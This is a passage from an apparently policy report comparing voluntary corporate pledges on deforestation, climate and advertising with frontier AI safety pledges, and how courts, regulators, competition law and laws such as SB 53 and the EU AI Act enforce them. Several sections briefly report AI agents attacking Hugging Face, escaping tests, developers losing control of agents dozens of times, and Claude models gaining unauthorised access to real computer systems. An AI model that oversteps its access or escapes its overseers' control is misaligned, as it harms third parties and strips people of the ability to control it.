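In the incentive condition, a scorecard mainly raises p, the chance that someone notices a broken promise. F, the penalty, depends on whether a customer, lender or regulator acts on the score. For example, customers dropped the palm oil company IOI in 2016 because of the RSPO's public finding. KLD's readers were investors choosing which shares to hold.

Lenders could do the same for forests, but many have no rule requiring them to look at a score. Global Canopy's *59% of assessed financial institutions still do not have a deforestation policy* (2026) covers the 150 institutions that provide the most finance to Forest 500 companies. Those without a policy include BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers.

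A regulator can make the same evidence much more expensive to ignore. The EU deforestation law will require companies to show that their EU imports and exports are deforestation-free, according to Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking it must be at least 4% of a company's EU turnover. To comply, companies need the tracing systems that Forest 500 assessments had covered for years. Even a failing grade on the AI Safety Index has no legal effect. The Institute showed its experts how the indicators relate to laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, but only as background. An AI developer loses business over a D only if a customer or investor considers a D too low.

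## When a voluntary pledge becomes legally enforceable

A company can sometimes be fined over a voluntary pledge. A court may find that the pledge misled customers or investors, a legislature may make the promised conduct compulsory, or a law may require companies to publish their own policies and follow them. Courts and state lawyers have mostly used deception law to make companies change their wording. The EU's deforestation law is much stricter, but it has been delayed twice and is not due to apply until 30 December 2026. The laws that bind AI developers to their own safety policies are newer still, and it is unclear how firmly regulators will enforce them.

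### When a promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy statement from 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show three things to prove deception:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers were behaving reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

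The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. To prove that conduct was unfair, it must show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy a product. A company can mislead consumers in this way by advertising that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaking a commitment in it, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a set date might meet that standard if a company had advertised it to consumers. The promise to stop developing a model would be less likely to meet it, because companies set their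 own thresholds for stopping.

Promises can also mislead investors. In 2023 the Brazilian mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the US securities regulator's claims that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people.

To treat a broken promise as deception, a regulator usually has to show that the promise was misleading from the start, or that the company kept repeating it after it stopped being true. Breaking the promise is not enough, since a company may mean what it says and later change its mind. A statement about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", is therefore easier to challenge than a promise about 2050.

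### What happened to misleading green claims

In March 2024 an Amsterdam court examined 19 environmental claims by the Dutch airline KLM and ruled that 15 of them had misled consumers. Many were too vague, or too optimistic about what tree planting and alternative fuels could do. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements, so the court did not order a correction. It said KLM could still tell customers about its climate ambitions if it did so honestly and concretely.

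In October 2025, a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled consumers by saying that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition while it was expanding oil and gas production. The court ordered it to remove the statements and pay €8,000 to each of three campaign groups, but rejected the groups' complaints about statements on gas and biofuels.

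New York's attorney general sued the US arm of the meatpacker JBS in 2024, arguing that it had promised to reach net zero by 2040 without a viable plan to do so. A judge dismissed the first version of the case but allowed the state to revise it. In a November 2025 settlement, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million towards climate-friendly farming, report to the state for three years, and describe net zero as a goal rather than a pledge.

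None of the three outcomes required the company to cut its emissions, and the JBS settlement replaced a firm promise with a softer one. Vague wording protects a company because it is hard to prove false. American courts also treat some boasts as "puffery", claims that no reasonable customer would rely on, and US securities law shields many forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings.

Vague or aspirational wording does not always protect a company. KLM lost partly because its claims were vague, and in August 2024 an appeals court in Washington, DC, revived a case against Coca-Cola after finding that aspirational statements can mislead. A 2024 EU directive, due to apply from 27 September 2026, bans claims about a company's future environmental performance unless the company has a detailed public plan, with measurable, dated targets, that an independent expert regularly checks. The ban does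 not cover promises about AI safety.

### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The news came a day after developers signed the voluntary White House agreement, but the inquiry may be unrelated to it. The agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

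In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing and privacy materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

The argument that the FTC can act on public commitments relies on the history of online privacy. The US had no general privacy law, but websites published privacy policies, and from the late 1990s the FTC treated false statements in them as deception. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and put the company under an order in 2012. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. If an AI developer falsely tells customers that it tests models in secure conditions, the FTC could use the same method without a new AI law.

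This argument has several difficulties. The FTC could struggle to prove that a statement about how a developer isolates its experiments was material, because few people may choose a chatbot for that reason, whereas Facebook users relied directly on the privacy settings they chose. Safety frameworks also contain many qualifiers such as "as appropriate", which make a breach harder to prove. And the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. The $5 billion penalty was possible because Facebook had broken an existing order.

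It is unclear how strictly the Federal Trade Commission will enforce voluntary AI pledges. Under its chair, Andrew Ferguson, it has generally regulated business less aggressively and followed President Trump's priorities, though it has pursued cases against Meta and Amazon. Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause.

### California sues OpenAI

California has already made a similar argument in court. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and says the company admitted losing control of its agents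 more than 80 times during testing.

These allegations mostly concern what OpenAI said it was already doing, so the state's case does not have to rest entirely on a promise about the future. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

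California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. The total can be large when a court counts thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

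### A law that replaces the pledge

Deception law applies only to what a company has said. The EU deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, applies whether or not a company ever promised anything. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Before selling such goods in the EU or exporting them, a company must:

1. collect the coordinates of every plot where the commodity was produced
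2. confirm that nobody has cleared forest there since 31 December 2020, and that production was legal
3. assess the remaining risk and reduce it where necessary
4. file a statement in the EU's central database

The regulation's cut-off date works much like the Amazon Soy Moratorium's, but the EU allows some soy that the moratorium's signatories refused, such as soy grown on Amazon land that a farmer legally cleared of forest in 2015. The regulation protects only forest, so it leaves out much of the Cerrado's savanna. It also can't stop farmers from selling deforestation-linked soy outside the EU.

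National governments set the penalties. According to Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation Regulation Officially Postponed Again* (2026), the maximum fine is at least 4% of EU turnover, and penalties may also include confiscation of goods or revenue and, for serious or repeated breaches, a temporary ban on trading the commodities.

The rules were due to apply from 30 December 2024. Lawmakers postponed them twice, by a year each time, so large and medium-sized companies must comply from 30 December 2026 and most smaller ones from 30 June 2027. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* reports that the EU blamed an IT system that could not handle the data, while trading partners and industry groups said they were not ready. Lawmakers also reduced the paperwork with the second postponement. Only the company that first places a product on the market has to file a full statement,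 according to National Law Review's *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026*.

By late 2026 the start date still stood, and the European Commission had shown little interest in reopening the main text. But Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reports that the Commission opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not naming or notifying the authorities that would enforce the law. The four countries have two months to respond. Importers there could be bound by the law before any authority is ready to inspect them.

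### Laws that make developers follow their own policies

AI laws in the US and EU leave many of the details to the developer but can penalise it for failing to follow its own policy:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| How a broken promise becomes a violation | The developer fails to follow its published safety framework | The same | The breach shows that the developer failed in its legal duties on severe risks |
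| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois' SB 315 takes the same general approach as the other state laws.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. The framework must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the law does not set the thresholds. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

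A September 2026 allegation against OpenAI is an example. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticised companies' compliance with the Seoul pledge, said it found no such tiers for the three major models OpenAI released between June and September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

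OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it and the newer one cannot fully substitute for each other.

This is a watchdog's accusation, not an official finding. If California agreed, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if it treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted all 12 missing ratings separately.

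Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change. A company can therefore put its most demanding promises in one document and its legal duties in another, though it could still break the law by making false statements about its safety.

In the EU, a voluntary code explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to write a framework, follow it and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Mistral signed, so it may have to give regulators the kind of document it failed to publish after Seoul. The public may see only a summary, because the code requires publication only where needed to deal with the risks.

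### Do pledges prepare the ground for law?

Several laws are based partly on voluntary pledges. SB 53 made publishing a safety framework a legal duty 16 months after companies promised in Seoul to do so. The EU deforestation regulation uses a cut-off date and plot-level tracing, which traders had already tested. Companies that have paid to meet a pledge may also want the law to bind their competitors. Nestlé and Ferrero, for example, opposed the second postponement of the EU rules.

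A pledge's public failure can also help bring about a law. In October 2020, as the Consumer Goods Forum's deadline approached, the European Parliament formally requested a deforestation law, arguing that voluntary schemes were not enough. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but changed its position after an accident rather than a missed deadline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after its models attacked Hugging Face.

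The evidence that pledges delay laws is weaker, although Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter rules. The EU banned illegally logged timber in 2010, the year of the Forum's pledge, but did not pass a similar law for soy and palm oil until 2023. The pledge may have reduced pressure for that law, but these crops were also harder to trace than timber, and nobody knows whether lawmakers would have acted sooner without the pledge. The two later postponements of the 2023 law had other causes. The EU proposed its rule on removing terrorist content before companies signed the Christchurch Call, so the Call could not have delayed that proposal.

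The White House meeting of September 2026 also fits the claim that pledges delay laws, because it produced a voluntary pledge and no movement towards regulation. But Trump already opposed new rules, so he might have blocked them even without the pledge.

Pledges may affect how strict a law is more than when it arrives. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53, which followed a year later, mainly requires them to publish policies and follow them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Existing pledges gave lawmakers a milder model to copy, but the veto and the lobbying may be enough to explain the weaker law.

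### Liability can teach companies to promise less

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said of companies under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI faces an accusation because it promised specific risk tiers. A competitor that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to accuse, even if it did less.

Suppose a developer promises an outside test before every release and expects to miss one test a year. If it has a 50% chance of paying a $1 million penalty for missing it, the promise costs an average of $500,000 a year. The developer can avoid that cost by running the test or by changing "will" to "may" in its next framework. Changing the word is cheaper unless customers or regulators object. The large platforms similarly cut their promises before audits of the EU disinformation code began.

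A careful developer that fears a penalty for one honest mistake may drop useful promises as well as empty ones. Lawmakers can limit this by setting minimum requirements that companies cannot remove. SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover, and the EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their frameworks say. The deforestation regulation depends least on what companies pledge, because soy importers must provide the same proof regardless of what they have promised.

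## How governments and competition law drove companies out of pledges

After the EU adopted its deforestation law, Brazilian states passed laws that penalised companies for refusing soy from newly cleared land. The Amazon Soy Moratorium lost its main members in January 2026. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance and GARM, an advertisers' body, had already closed. Companies left these groups after governments or opponents in court made membership expensive, not because anyone had caught them breaking their promises. Competition law was the most prominent threat, but no court had ruled that any of the three groups was an illegal cartel when its members left.

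### Why a joint pledge can look like a cartel

One trader can usually refuse a farmer's soy for any reason, but if all the main traders agree to refuse it, the farmer may have nobody else to sell to at a fair price. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, so banks that agree not to lend to coal companies, or advertisers that agree not to buy space on a website, also risk breaking it.

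In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court roughly asks:

1. Did competitors agree on something? It is not enough that they made similar decisions separately, although shared rules and meetings can be evidence of an agreement.
2. Is the agreement of a kind that courts condemn automatically, such as price-fixing and some boycotts?
3. If not, did it harm competition? The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, for instance by giving buyers better information. They may still lose if they could have achieved this in a less restrictive way.

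A benefit to the public is a poor defence under this test. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court considered only the effect on competition. By that reasoning, American traders could not defend a boycott just by showing that it had saved a forest.

EU law is more lenient. It permits an agreement that restricts competition if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Guidelines from 2023 describe how companies can agree on sustainability standards with little legal risk. Among other conditions, joining must be voluntary and members must not share more commercial information than the standard requires.

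### The case against the soy traders

On 18 August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the trade bodies Abiove and Anec and 30 trading companies. A committee of the lower house of Congress had complained about the moratorium. CADE's investigators argued that competitors had set up the working group to agree on conditions for buying soy, and that this was anticompetitive. If CADE's tribunal convicted the companies, it could fine each between 0.1% and 20% of a year's turnover.

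The investigators also ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop sharing information about soy purchases and take its documents offline. The fine for disobeying would be 250,000 reais a day, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026) by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse Advogados. The order would have removed the shared list of blocked farms, and with it most of the traders' ability to detect violations.

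A federal judge suspended the order a week later, objecting that a single official had imposed such drastic measures without addressing opinions in favor of the pact from federal prosecutors, the government's lawyers and the environment ministry (Justiça Federal da 1ª Região, 2025). The judge did not decide whether the pact was a cartel.

CADE's tribunal considered the appeals on 30 September. It announced that it had upheld the order but postponed it until 1 January 2026, while Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) reported the same vote as a ruling in the traders' favour. Both descriptions are fair, because the order stood but the traders gained three months. Carlos Jacques, the commissioner in charge of the case, had opposed any delay. He argued that competitors can weaken competition by sharing information on suppliers and sales volumes, even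 if they never discuss prices.

### The tax law and the exit

In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax benefits to companies in agreements such as the soy moratorium. Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino suspended the law that December, but in April 2025 he allowed it to apply from 1 January 2026 (*No STF, Toffoli vota contra suspensão de processos sobre moratória da soja*, 2026). He reasoned that a state need not grant new tax benefits to companies that make demands the law does not, as quoted in a colleague's written vote (STF, 2025).

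In November 2025 Dino also froze every court and CADE case about the moratorium until the Supreme Court had ruled. The tax law was not on hold in January, which suggests that it was the immediate cause of the exit, although the frozen competition case still gave companies a reason to worry.

Companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year in tax benefits, according to state estimates that the growers' leader Lucas Beber cited in Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026). These benefits increase S in the incentive condition, because a company could now keep them only by giving up the pledge. Monitoring was as good as before, and customers could still punish a trader for buying soy from cleared land. Those penalties had offset the profit on some blocked soy, but evidently they were not enough to offset the loss of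 tax benefits on the whole business.

On 5 January Mato Grosso's governor announced that the trade association Abiove and major traders were leaving the Amazon conservation pact. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) found that about two-thirds of the participating companies were no longer listed on the pact's website. Abiove, whose members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus, said each company would now be responsible for its own conservation commitments.

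The Supreme Court began hearing the main cases in March, then paused them for mediation between growers, traders, prosecutors and environmental groups. The talks ended without agreement in June, according to Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026). On 12 August the court upheld the tax laws of Mato Grosso and neighbouring Rondônia, but declared the moratorium constitutional. "Anyone who wants to follow a more restrictive purchasing policy can do so," Dino said, as translated from TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Only Edson Fachin, the court's president, voted against the tax laws, saying a state should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

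CADE dismissed its own case in September because of the ruling, without deciding whether the pact had harmed competition. On 7 October it rejected a last appeal by the Mato Grosso growers' association and fined the association 250,000 reais for trying to delay the proceedings, but a federal court suspended the fine a week later. The traders had won the competition case, but Associated Press' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) noted that Abiove spoke of the moratorium in the past tense after the August ruling. The growers' association promised to fight any agreement that brought the restrictions back.

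### Deforestation since the exit

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful forecast. It estimates that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of additional deforestation over ten years. Like the manuscript it was published from, it assumes, without testing, that the pact had kept its early effectiveness. It also leaves out the Amazon's growing biofuel industry. A preliminary study by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, a Brazilian non-profit, estimated that the end of the pact would increase Amazon deforestation by up to 30% by 2045. An environment ministry official questioned whether that estimate allowed for companies' own policies and foreign import laws.

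In the first official figures, Brazil's space research institute, INPE, estimates that the Amazon lost 3,335 km² of forest between August 2025 and July 2026, 41.8% less than in the previous 12 months and the lowest annual loss since measurements began in 1988. Exame's *Desmatamento cai 41% na Amazônia e 23% no Cerrado* (2026) gives a fall of 46.7% for Mato Grosso. The growers had already told the Supreme Court that a fall in early 2026 disproved the "alarmist" forecasts. Abiove replied that the fall reflected nearly two decades of the moratorium and public policy working together.

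These figures can't settle the argument, because they cover only seven months after the exit and a farmer may wait years between clearing land and planting soy on it. Forest loss also fell by about 46% in the state of Amazonas and 45% in Pará, so Mato Grosso's fall was not unusual. Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* reports that the government credits stricter enforcement, but cautions that no single measure explains the drop.

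The forecast could still be right. The predicted extra clearing averages 1,400 km² a year, but total deforestation fell by about 2,400 km² in the latest year, so better enforcement could hide the whole effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare soy-suitable land with other land again, as Heilmayr and colleagues did for the pact's first decade.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN's environment programme convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting industries. Each bank set its own targets, and the alliance had no list of companies that members had to refuse to finance. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak.

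In October 2022, the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from six large US banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Texas had also barred some public business with companies it judged to be boycotting fossil fuels, so a bank could lose work on the state's bonds because of its climate policy.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan followed within about five weeks, and large Canadian and Japanese banks left in the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal, but HSBC still left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work after most global banks had left. On 3 October 2025 the alliance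 announced that its members had voted to close it, although its guidance remained public.

The banks' withdrawal may have done the climate little harm, because their commitments had little measurable effect on lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used confidential records of bank loans in 19 European countries to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments, chiefly through the alliance, with banks that had not. Committed banks reduced their lending to the industries they had targeted, but other banks reduced theirs by about as much. The estimates rule out an additional cut of more than 2.6% by the committed banks. Loan prices did not diverge between the two groups either, and companies were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had made a commitment.

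The comparison is useful because lending also fell at other banks, so a simple before-and-after study would have overstated the alliance's effect. But it covers only a few years of a pledge with targets for 2030 and 2050, and its findings apply mainly to Europe. The comparison would also understate the effect if membership influenced other banks. Member banks' environmental ratings did improve as soon as they made the commitment, just as companies' ratings improved when they announced emissions targets.

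### Asset managers and advertisers

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative was a similar group for companies that invest other people's money. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to push down coal production. The firms denied it. BlackRock left the initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities a few days later. It later loosened its commitment, dropping the requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050.

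The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote shared definitions of harmful content so that compancould keep their advertisements away from it. In July 2024 a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM of organising boycotts. On 6 August X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising after Elon Musk bought the platform. The federation closed GARM within days, before a court had ruled on the claims. It denied breaking competition law but said the allegations had drained GARM's resources.

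### Why companies left together

| | Soy moratorium | Banking alliance | GARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | Refuse soy from land cleared after July 2008 | Set individual targets for reaching net zero by 2050 | Use common definitions of harmful content |
| Main cost of staying | Loss of state tax benefits | State investigations and possible loss of public business | Legal fees and a congressional inquiry |
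| How it ended | Main traders left in January 2026 | Large banks left over nine months, then members closed it | Parent body closed it within days |

Members left in clusters partly because they faced the same threat at the same time. The tax law applied to every trader from 1 January, and every American bank could see that the federal government was about to become more hostile to climate policy.

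Departures also encourage further departures. Campaigners criticise the first bank to leave much more than the tenth. The remaining members become easier targets for investigators, and the benefit of membership, M in the incentive condition, shrinks as well-known members leave, which is almost exactly the reason Barclays gave for leaving. GARM is different because its parent body closed it, so its members did not have to leave one by one.

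### Did these groups restrain competition?

The complaint is most plausible for soy. The traders handled most of the region's crop and openly agreed not to buy from certain farmers, who often had to accept lower prices from smaller buyers. Justice Dias Toffoli shared some of the growers' objections and called the pact a cartel, but he thought CADE should decide the matter.

But a buyers' cartel normally tries to pay less, and average soy prices were similar inside and outside the area the pact covered. Rausch and colleagues take this as evidence against price-fixing. Dino concluded that the pact was a legitimate use of private freedom to protect the environment.

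The growers also argued that the pact had brought no environmental benefit to offset its costs. They relied on a study in which a Brazilian competition institute claimed that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation. Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil (2026) said the study's methods were flawed.

The case against the banking alliance looks much weaker. If members did not cut lending to polluting industries more than other banks did, it is hard to see how the alliance deprived those industries of credit. Critics on the left cited evidence of this to call the alliance ineffective, and the same evidence is its best defence against the charge of being a cartel. The case against GARM falls somewhere in between. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their brands away from violent or hateful posts, but a shared standard could become a boycott if members also agreed which websites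 to avoid.

### Whether companies do better alone

A company that acts alone largely avoids the charge of conspiring with competitors. It may still face political pressure, and Rausch and colleagues warn that states could deny tax benefits over individual sourcing commitments too. Most of the traders that left the moratorium still have public commitments to reduce deforestation. ADM, Bunge and Cargill had all published their own policies before they left.

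Traders' separate soy policies will probably protect less forest than the pact did, even if traders follow them. Each company has to pay for its own monitoring and may apply a different rule. Farmers with newly cleared land can sell to the least strict buyer, and a trader can send deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest elsewhere. Abiove and others have also proposed relying on Brazil's Forest Code, which would allow soy from legally cleared land.

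Rausch and colleagues suggest that the government could instead publish a list of farms with no deforestation since 2008, which a 2023 decree already allows. Any trader could consult the list without sharing information with its competitors, which would address much of CADE's concern. Traders would still need a reason to refuse to buy from farms that aren't on the list.

HSBC and Barclays said they would keep their net-zero goals after leaving the alliance, but Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for financed emissions in February 2025, about two months after it left. A bank's own policy can work if it is specific and borrowers have few other lenders. Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* found that coal companies that depended on banks that had stopped or restricted coal lending borrowed less than other coal companies and were more likely to close coal plants.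 Those policies required banks to refuse or reduce loans to coal companies, whereas a member of the alliance could keep its promise for years without turning away any customer.

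## Who can make a frontier AI company pay for breaking its word

Frontier AI developers depend on customers, suppliers, investors and staff, just as coal companies depend on banks, and any of these groups could in theory penalise a developer for breaking a safety pledge. But the best-documented penalty from a customer came in February 2026, when the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two safety restrictions on the use of its models. Developers slowed some of their work that year, mostly because of incidents and worrying test results and seldom because a pledge required it.

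### Customers and governments

Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier decide how it used a tool it had bought. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that when talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The measures threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with defence suppliers.

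Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a judge in California permanently blocked the Defense Department's supply chain risk label, ruling that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a separate label under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in department work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

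In the incentive condition, the lost business adds to S, because Anthropic could have kept that business by dropping the limits. It kept the limits anyway, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up business to keep its word. But these limits concerned how customers used a model, and keeping them did not require Anthropic to delay one.

The dispute also shows how hard it is for a customer to drop a model it relies on. A month after the blacklisting, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

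Other officials have pressed developers to be more careful. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, criticised Anthropic in a follow-up letter for taking about three months to notice the first incident. The FTC has opened its inquiry, and California has sued OpenAI. Yet Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Developers therefore cannot easily predict whether the government will penalise them for too little caution or too much.

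Private businesses could also switch to another provider, but they may have little reason to, because a broken safety pledge often endangers someone other than the customer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a law firm using ChatGPT could carry on as before.

### Suppliers, investors and insurers

Frontier developers need a lot of computing power, which only a few companies can supply. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that had abandoned its safety promises, much as soy traders refused to buy from farms with newly cleared land. But the largest cloud companies own stakes in the developers. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at about 27% and reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If either company cut off the developer it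 had invested in, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would also sell less if developers trained fewer models.

Investors have similarly mixed interests. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft document for a possible stock market listing while calling for slower AI progress. A listing would make misleading safety statements riskier because shareholders could sue over them. It would also bring in investors who want fast growth and may welcome the end of a promise to pause.

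An insurer could charge a careless developer more, or insist on outside tests before covering it. This would work only if developers needed the insurance. It would work poorly for the worst accidents, which could cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay. Beyond that point, a larger accident would not increase the developer's penalty.

### Why soy is a poor model

The soy traders stood between worried buyers in Europe and the farmers who bore most of the cost. No company holds that position in AI. An AI developer acts as both trader and farmer, since it signs the pledge, builds the model that might be dangerous, and loses the income if it holds the model back. Cloud companies come closest to the traders' position, but they own shares in AI developers, and the traders had no such stake in the farms.

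Soy farmers could also expand onto land that was already open. A developer that delays a model has only its older ones to sell, and customers may prefer a rival's newer model. Traders could refuse a farm's soy after the farmer had cleared the forest, in the hope of deterring others, but if an AI model caused a catastrophe, a penalty afterwards would come too late.

Chemicals and nuclear power are closer comparisons, because one company's accident in those industries can harm all the others. There are only a few frontier developers, so each has a lot to lose from public anger or strict new laws. Events in July 2026 suggest that they respond to each other's accidents. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found three incidents of its own.

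### What employees can do

Skilled researchers can choose between developers, so a good reputation for safety may help a company recruit. Dario Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. This recruiting advantage would be part of M, the benefit of keeping one's word. thezvi warns that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's appeal.

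In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the public letter "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

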